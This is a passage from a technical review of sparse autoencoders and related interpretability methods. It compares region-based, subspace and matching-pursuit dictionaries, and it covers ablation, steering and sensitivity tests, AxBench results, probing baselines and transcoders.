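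A partial theory already exists for how directions are arranged on the counting curve. Neighbouring character counts have similar directions, but as the gap between counts grows, the overlap between their directions becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points in six dimensions that attracted their close neighbours and repelled the rest. The interference therefore results from limited space, as the superposition hypothesis holds, but the order of the counts determines which ones interfere. Mendel did not offer a general theory and thought each structure might need its own explanation.

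### Regions and subspaces as units

If single directions are the wrong units for some concepts, one could look for larger units from the start. A mixture of factor analysers divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions along which its members vary. It models an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ span a local subspace, and z gives the position within it. Rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves the model unchanged, so it singles out a subspace in each region and no direction within it.

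In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) trained such mixtures on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered broad themes, such as films, with local directions for different genres. Others covered a single word, such as "National", where one direction corresponded to sports leagues and another to committees.

They compared the mixtures with public SAEs in three ways:

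- On a causal editing test like the earlier one with Paris and Tokyo, the mixture scored 86% on Gemma and the SAE 72% when the fact to change was the continent. It was ahead on all eight comparisons of this kind, including a multiple-choice task, though a supervised method won six of them.
- When they steered the model's text by moving activations towards a region's centre, the median score was about twice that of SAE latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in one layer. Simply prompting the model worked better than either.
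- Measured by size, 96% of the mixture's contributions to an activation were interpretable in context, compared with 29% for SAEs.

The last comparison is the weakest because the tests differed. A language model judged whether each SAE latent's published description fit the context. People judged the mixture's local part by whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared something that distant members of the region lacked. The BERT experiment described earlier shows that neighbours often share a topic anyway.

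Users of the method have to choose how many regions and local dimensions to use. Shafran and colleagues tried about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions with ten dimensions each, and using more regions made each one narrower. Like latents, regions can split a concept between them. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and separate regions for happiness and surprise lay within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Because the model describes each activation mainly by one region, it does not naturally represent a sum of unrelated features.

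A subspace SAE still reconstructs each activation as a sum of learned directions, but it applies the sparsity rule to groups of latents rather than to single latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) describe this design in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. On each input, the SAE keeps the groups with the largest values and lets every coordinate within them vary freely, so a single group can represent any point on a circle.

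They also prove a lower bound on how many latents an SAE needs to represent a multidimensional feature. Suppose the feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace, and the SAE can use only k latents at a time, where k is smaller than d. To keep the error below ε for activations of length t, the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to (t/ε)^((d−k)/k). With one active latent, halving the error takes about twice as many latents for a circle and at least about 32 times as many for a six-dimensional feature.

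On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time, to ordinary SAEs with the same total number of directions and 120 active latents. The middle column shows the best result among TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictive performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Complete absorption of first-letter features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
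| Average absorption in ten families, such as weekdays and colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at telling members of a family apart | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption for families by scoring a whole group of six directions against single latents, which explains part of the result. For first letters, they scored single coordinates in both SAEs, and the subspace SAE still did better. Its lower interpretability score is understandable because a group that covers several related values is harder to describe in one phrase.

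Users must choose how wide the groups are, how many there are and how many may be active. Reducing the width from six to two raised average family absorption from 24% to 43%. Wide groups, however, may combine several features. One group in the GPT-2 dictionary responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the subspace, so it may be a mixture by the definition of Engels and colleagues. Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that shrinks dimensions a group does not need, but this does not show whether the remaining ones belong to one feature.

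Hierarchies of concepts raise another difficulty. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) address it by changing the encoder. They assume that the directions for general and specific concepts are at right angles, while those for concepts at the same level may overlap. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "cat" (0, 1, 0) and "dog" (0, 0.6, 0.8). If a dog is represented as twice "animal" plus "dog", the activation is (2, 0.6, 0.8), and plain dot products give 2 for "animal", 1 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". A matching-pursuit encoder instead starts with the largest dot product and subtracts 2 × "animal". It then selects "dog" as the best fit to the remainder, (0, 0.6, 0.8), and subtracts that too. The remainder is now zero, so "cat" is not activated.

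The matching-pursuit SAE was the only one tested that preserved relations both within and between levels of artificial concept trees. Each further step reduces the error, so users can change the number of steps after training. The SAE's success on these trees may not carry over to more crowded spaces, since matching-pursuit SAEs missed the true features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. The method also keeps single directions as its units, so it does not solve the problem of circular features.

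### Latents as a starting point

Researchers found several of these structures by looking at SAE latents first. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress explaining line breaking with probes and interventions alone, because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They suspected a curve only after they saw several counting latents active at once with different strengths. They describe latents as an unsupervised entry point, and they call the extra work of piecing many small units together a "complexity tax".

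Researchers have not settled how best to group latents into larger structures. Engels and colleagues found their circles by comparing decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used firing patterns. Their statistical model estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. In a test on nine latents for days, colours and temperature, this method separated the three families well, but decoder similarity did not. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, it recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

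We do not know how many concepts need more than one direction. Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as ubiquitous, but they chose most of their examples because those concepts vary continuously. One of the researchers who found the weekday circles later wrote that, among about 2,000 groups of Mistral latents, only those for days and months seemed clearly interesting. That count may be too low, because people looking through two-dimensional plots notice a circle more easily than a shape that needs five dimensions.

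## Whether the directions are useful, and whether the model uses them

Latents helped researchers find the weekday circle and the counting curve, although no single latent represents either one. A direction can therefore help someone inspect a model without being a variable the model computes with. A latent can also match a variable the model does compute with and still be of little use, if a simpler method finds that variable with less effort.

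To show that SAE directions are useful, researchers have to choose a task and compare SAEs with other methods given the same information. To show that a model computes with a direction, they have to change activations along it, observe the output, and check that the effect depends on the direction of the change and not only on its size.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero on inputs where it is active. Steering raises the activation, often on inputs where the latent is inactive. To change latent i from fᵢ to a new value fᵢ′, one adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation h:

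h′ = h + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this edit preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose the activation is (5, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (4.5, 0), using one latent along (1, 0). Ablating the latent with the formula leaves (0.5, 1), which is the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Passing the edited reconstruction to the next layer instead would leave (0, 0). This would delete the unreconstructed part too, so any effect on the output would combine the two deletions.

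Even a clean edit can mislead, because it can change a model's answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which this happened. As a two-dimensional example, suppose a concept moves activations between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but later layers use only the second coordinate, which is always zero. The concept then has no effect on the output. Suppose we now edit the first activation so that its projection onto the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) matches the second activation's. The projection falls from 0.71 to −0.71, which moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the output changes, and the diagonal looks like the direction that the model uses for the concept.

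An SAE trained on these activations would learn (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because the data never vary along the diagonal. Both latents would be easy to describe, but ablating either would have no effect. Ablating something the model does use can also have no effect, for example when the model stores a fact in two places and uses both, but either is enough.

### Sensitivity to SAE directions

Testing latents one at a time does not show whether SAE directions as a group have unusual influence. Jack Lindsey investigated this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), using an SAE trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model. When a latent was active, he either set its activation to zero or doubled it. This increased the model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. Lindsey called the results preliminary but thought they supported the idea that SAE directions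 are "high-leverage" ways to influence the output.

He also noted that random directions are a weak baseline. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, which the model may not use. A random direction mixes both kinds, while an SAE learns directions along which the data vary. Directions that follow this variation could therefore beat random ones even if they had no relation to the network's features.

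Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, designed a stricter comparison. They drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and used the difference within each pair as a direction. An earlier experiment had used the difference between a random vector and the activation under test. Moving in that direction partly erases the activation, which has a large effect for reasons unrelated to the random vector.

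They moved activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by increasing distances along each kind of direction, using about two million tokens. They measured the effect on the output by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. On average, SAE directions had a larger effect than uniformly random ones in every SAE tested. Their effect was larger than that of the covariance-matched directions in some cases and smaller in others, depending on the type of SAE and its L0.

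Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects. This may be because sparser SAEs find more important features or because, as Daniel Lee (2024) suggests in a longer forum version of the paper, their directions lie closer to the top principal components. The comparison with matched directions also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because Lee and Heimersheim tested latents that were inactive in the text. A model may respond weakly when a direction for French law is added to its activations on a recipe, even if it uses that direction in legal documents.

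The results still weaken the argument from Lindsey's experiment, because they suggest that much of the advantage over random directions comes from the overall shape of the distribution of activations, which principal component analysis also captures.

### Plateaus around real activations

Under the superposition hypothesis, features interfere with one another, so a network needs some way to suppress the resulting small errors. Small changes to an activation should therefore have little effect on the output. A change along one feature's direction should overcome this suppression at a smaller size than a change spread over thousands of features.

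Stefan Heimersheim (2024) reported the first effect in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. When he rotated real activations from an early layer towards random ones, the output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. He found no such plateau around artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution. He also found that the plateau around real activations was shorter towards another real activation, as the second prediction implies. After the work with Lee, he wrote that he was less confident in this second result because the choice of baseline might explain much of it.

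If an activation is just a sum of a few SAE latents, an artificial activation built from latents should have a plateau around it, as real activations do. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations lacked these plateaus. Choosing latents with realistic statistics and geometric relations made the artificial activations behave more like real ones, but the plateaus were still missing. This fits Mendel's argument that a list of latents leaves out structure that matters to the network. It is weaker evidence against the latents themselves, since the method of combining them may have been wrong.

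### The effect of reconstruction errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the part of an activation that an SAE misses is harmless noise. He replaced GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions, and compared the effect with that of moving the same activations an equal distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, in every layer. He called the errors pathological because an SAE seemed to make exactly the mistakes to which the model was most sensitive.

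When Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with their matched directions, most of the difference disappeared. At layer 6, the reconstruction error and a matched change of equal length had nearly the same effect. In other layers, the error sometimes had a larger effect than the matched change and sometimes a smaller one, and they could not explain why.

So the errors have the same effect as a typical realistic change, which means they remove information that the model uses. They are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. It also finds that the contexts that larger SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same as for smaller ones. An explanation of a model's output that uses only latents therefore omits something systematic.

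One response is to include the errors in the explanation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the latents responsible for particular behaviours in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and treated each SAE's error as an extra component. Ablating every latent separately would take too long, so they used linear approximations. The simplest estimates the change in output from ablating a latent as −fᵢ × gᵢ, where fᵢ is the latent's activation and gᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. One backward pass through the model gives gᵢ for every latent.

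In its summary of the work, Anthropic reports that human raters found the selected latents much easier to interpret than neurons, and that removing a small number of components could eliminate the model's ability to do a task. The removal result is direct evidence that some latents affect particular behaviours. But Anthropic also points out that counting errors as components has a limitation, because an SAE with no latents would give a very small circuit made entirely of errors, which would explain nothing.

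### Audits of individual latents in 2026

A latent's direction may match a feature's even if the latent never fires when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such cases in a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction was closest to the feature's, ignoring sign, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 as a match.

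In a well-trained TopK SAE, all 22 features had a matching latent, but two of those latents did not fire on any of 500 inputs containing their feature. In a poor SAE with too many active latents, 18 features had a match, and three of the matching latents never fired. Ablating the silent latents had no effect because they were already off, but adding a negative multiple of their directions strongly increased the matching feature in the network's output.

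This happens because the toy network stores some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A latent for one member of a pair has a cosine similarity of almost −1 with the other, and Bal's matching rule ignores the sign, so it matches both features to the same latent. But a latent's activation cannot be negative, so that latent cannot reconstruct the second feature, and the rule may have overlooked another latent that points the right way. The audit is therefore better evidence against unsigned cosine similarity as a measure of recovery than against the SAE. It also trained each SAE only once.

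Bal then tested an existing SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. The model's true features are unknown, so Bal estimated each concept's direction from the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. Only seven concepts had a latent whose similarity to the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept. Ablating a latent affected words related to its concept a median of only 1.6 times as much as words related to other concepts, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 5.3. We can't conclude much about the whole dictionary from seven latents, but the effects were far less specific than in the toy network.

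In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied whether latents can explain why a model gets a question wrong. They trained classifiers to predict errors from latents in two Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets. They then excluded latents that mainly tracked features such as the answer letter, the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. From the rest, they selected 55 based on how well the latents predicted errors and uncertainty and how their decoder directions affected the answers' scores. They edited these latents one at a time and measured the change in the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. As a control, they edited randomly chosen latents that were active on the test questions.

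| Where the edit took place | Average change in margin, selected latents | Average change in margin, random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Final token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

These averages ignore the direction of the change. The selected latents had more influence than random ones when edited in the question and options, but less when edited at the final token. Answers rarely changed. Of about 41,000 edits to selected latents in the question and options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the opposite. The direction of the effect also varied when Nourbakhsh and colleagues reordered the options or changed the prompt's format.

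The latents carried information about errors, and editing them had some effect. But a latent that made the model choose wrong answers should push in the same direction when the options appear in a different order. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context, rather than a mechanism that produces errors. The controls were other latents from the same SAE, so the experiment does not test whether SAE directions are better than other directions.

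Their comparison included HalluSAE, another method for finding error-related latents. A classifier using 100 latents chosen by HalluSAE had an average AUROC of 0.775, while one using 100 random active latents had 0.761. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) If almost any 100 latents predict errors about equally well, we can't tell from prediction alone which latents cause them.

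### Detection and steering on AxBench

If the goal is to detect a concept or make a model write about it, which method works best matters more than which variables the model itself uses. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The 500 concepts for each layer came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the SAE should have had a latent for each one. For each concept, the supervised methods trained on 72 texts that a language model wrote to contain it and 72 texts without it.

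In the detection test, each method had to separate new texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without it were deliberately difficult, such as ones using a word from the concept in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations along the concept's direction. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

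| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks. Training adjusts the direction to make texts about the concept more probable.

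The two SAE rows show that much of the detection problem comes from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose whichever latent best separated the training texts, the SAE closed about 90% of the gap between its original score and that of the difference in means. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but the published description pointed to a different latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Still, the better SAE result is barely above the score for counting words, which doesn't use the model's activations.

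Choosing latents with labelled texts did not improve steering. We should perhaps expect this, because the selection used only the latents' activations, and Liu and colleagues found that latents often promote a different concept from the one that activates them. The linear probe has the same problem, since it was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Neither way of choosing latents used their effect on the output, so the low steering scores do not rule out that the dictionary contains latents that steer better.

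The comparison has other weaknesses. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on its original version to steer a version trained to follow instructions. Language models also wrote the test data and judged the answers. But these problems are unlikely to explain why prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. Prompting also did better in the steering tests by Shafran and colleagues.

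Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result from CLaS-Bench, a 2026 test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference in means scored 84.5 when computed on the model's activations and 42.3 when computed on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

### Fair baselines for probing

Classifiers can also be trained on SAE latents. The latents are computed from the activation and lose some of its information, so a classifier trained on them can outperform one trained on the activation itself only if they make a good rule easier to learn. This could happen, for example, when there are few labelled examples and one latent already detects the property.

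The apparent advantage of SAE classifiers depends on which tokens' activations the ordinary classifier uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe positive results for SAE classifiers on Gemma models where the alternative used only the activation at a text's last token. If the evidence appears early in a long text, much of it may be missing from that activation, while an SAE classifier that combines latents from every token can still use it. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary classifier that learned how to weight the activations of all tokens, and this stronger alternative reduced the SAE's apparent advantage.

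Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their models and data. But it shows that beating a weak baseline is little evidence that SAE latents are useful. A fair comparison gives both classifiers the same tokens and labels.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

An SAE's main advantage over a probe is that it needs no labels, but all of these comparisons remove that advantage because the researchers chose the concept in advance. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Kenny Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends using SAEs to generate hypotheses. On this view, once researchers have found a concept with an SAE, a probe or a prompt may be the better tool for working with it.

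Gurnee and colleagues, for example, got the idea of a counting curve from latents. They then confirmed it by moving activations along the curve, a test that did not rely on the latents being the right units.

Discovery is therefore a less demanding standard than the five-part argument for SAE directions. A latent can lead to a correct hypothesis even if it changes between training runs or covers only part of a curve. But the hypothesis still needs a test on new data, because someone who reads thousands of descriptions will find some that seem to explain a model's behaviour only by coincidence.

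A fair test of SAEs for discovery would count the hypotheses they produce that survive such checks, and compare that count with the number that researchers find in the same time by clustering activations or reading the model's outputs. AxBench and the probing comparisons do not measure this, so they barely weaken the case for using SAEs for discovery. A single success does not prove that case, because we do not know how many other promising latents led nowhere.

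### Choosing directions by their effect on computation

An ordinary SAE's training objective does not account for what the model computes after the layer the SAE is trained on. To include that later computation, Dan Braun and colleagues used end-to-end SAEs in 2024, which are trained to keep the model's predictions the same when a reconstruction replaces the original activation. These SAEs can leave out anything that does not affect the output.

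The model may also reach the same predictions from the reconstruction through different computations in later layers, so a second version requires the activations in those layers to match as well. Lee and Heimersheim expected directions from both versions to have unusually strong effects on GPT-2's output, but their effects were no stronger than those of directions from ordinary SAEs. Directions from the first version had the weakest effects of the three. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the first version's directions spread more evenly over activation space, including parts that real activations seldom occupy.

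Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic proposed another rule in 2024, attribution dictionary learning. Let g be the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation. A latent's attribution, fᵢ(dᵢ · g), estimates how much it contributes to that loss. The proposed training objective adds two terms to the usual ones:

α(|f₁(d₁ · g)| + |f₂(d₂ · g)| + …) + β|(x − x̂) · g|.

The first term favours explanations in which few latents affect the output, and the second penalises reconstruction errors that affect it. In a brief test on a one-layer model, the latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones, though Olah and colleagues did not consider this conclusive.

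The first term does not remove the preference for combined latents. If the reconstruction is exact, the attributions add up to (x − b) · g, so the sum of their absolute values is at least |(x − b) · g|. For any input, a single latent pointing along x − b reaches this minimum. In the earlier example, the total absolute attribution of a latent for blue squares would therefore be no higher than that of separate latents for "blue" and "square", even if later layers read the two separately.

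Transcoders change what the dictionary has to reproduce. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them to imitate a feedforward layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. A transcoder receives the layer's input x and predicts its output y:

f = ReLU(Ex + c), ŷ = Df + b.

Training a transcoder minimises the error ‖y − ŷ‖² between the layer's output y and the transcoder's prediction ŷ, plus a sparsity penalty. The encoder rows are therefore input directions that help predict the layer's output, and the decoder columns are directions in which the layer writes. If a property of the input has no effect on the layer's output, representing it doesn't reduce the transcoder's error, so the transcoder need not represent it, but an SAE trained on the input would.

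Transcoders also make it easier to trace connections between layers. When latent i in one layer adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, its direct contribution to the input of latent j in a later layer is fᵢ(eⱼ · dᵢ), where eⱼ is latent j's encoder row. Only fᵢ depends on the text, because the weights fix eⱼ · dᵢ. With ordinary SAEs, a nonlinear layer can lie between two latents, so the strength of their connection may vary with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues used the fixed factors in "blind case studies", working out what latents respond to without looking at example texts. This is a stricter test than writing a description from examples, because a prediction made from the weights can then be checked against the texts.

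A transcoder may still reproduce a layer's output without computing it in the same way. If the layer responds to "blue" and "square" separately, it might write a vector for each, with the two vectors perpendicular and equal in length. In that case the sparsity penalty favours a single latent that writes both vectors for blue squares, as it does in an SAE. A transcoder for one feedforward layer also misses information that attention heads move between tokens and information that bypasses the layer. Transcoders tie directions more closely to the network's computation than SAEs do, but the number of latents and the sparsity setting still affect how finely they divide that computation.
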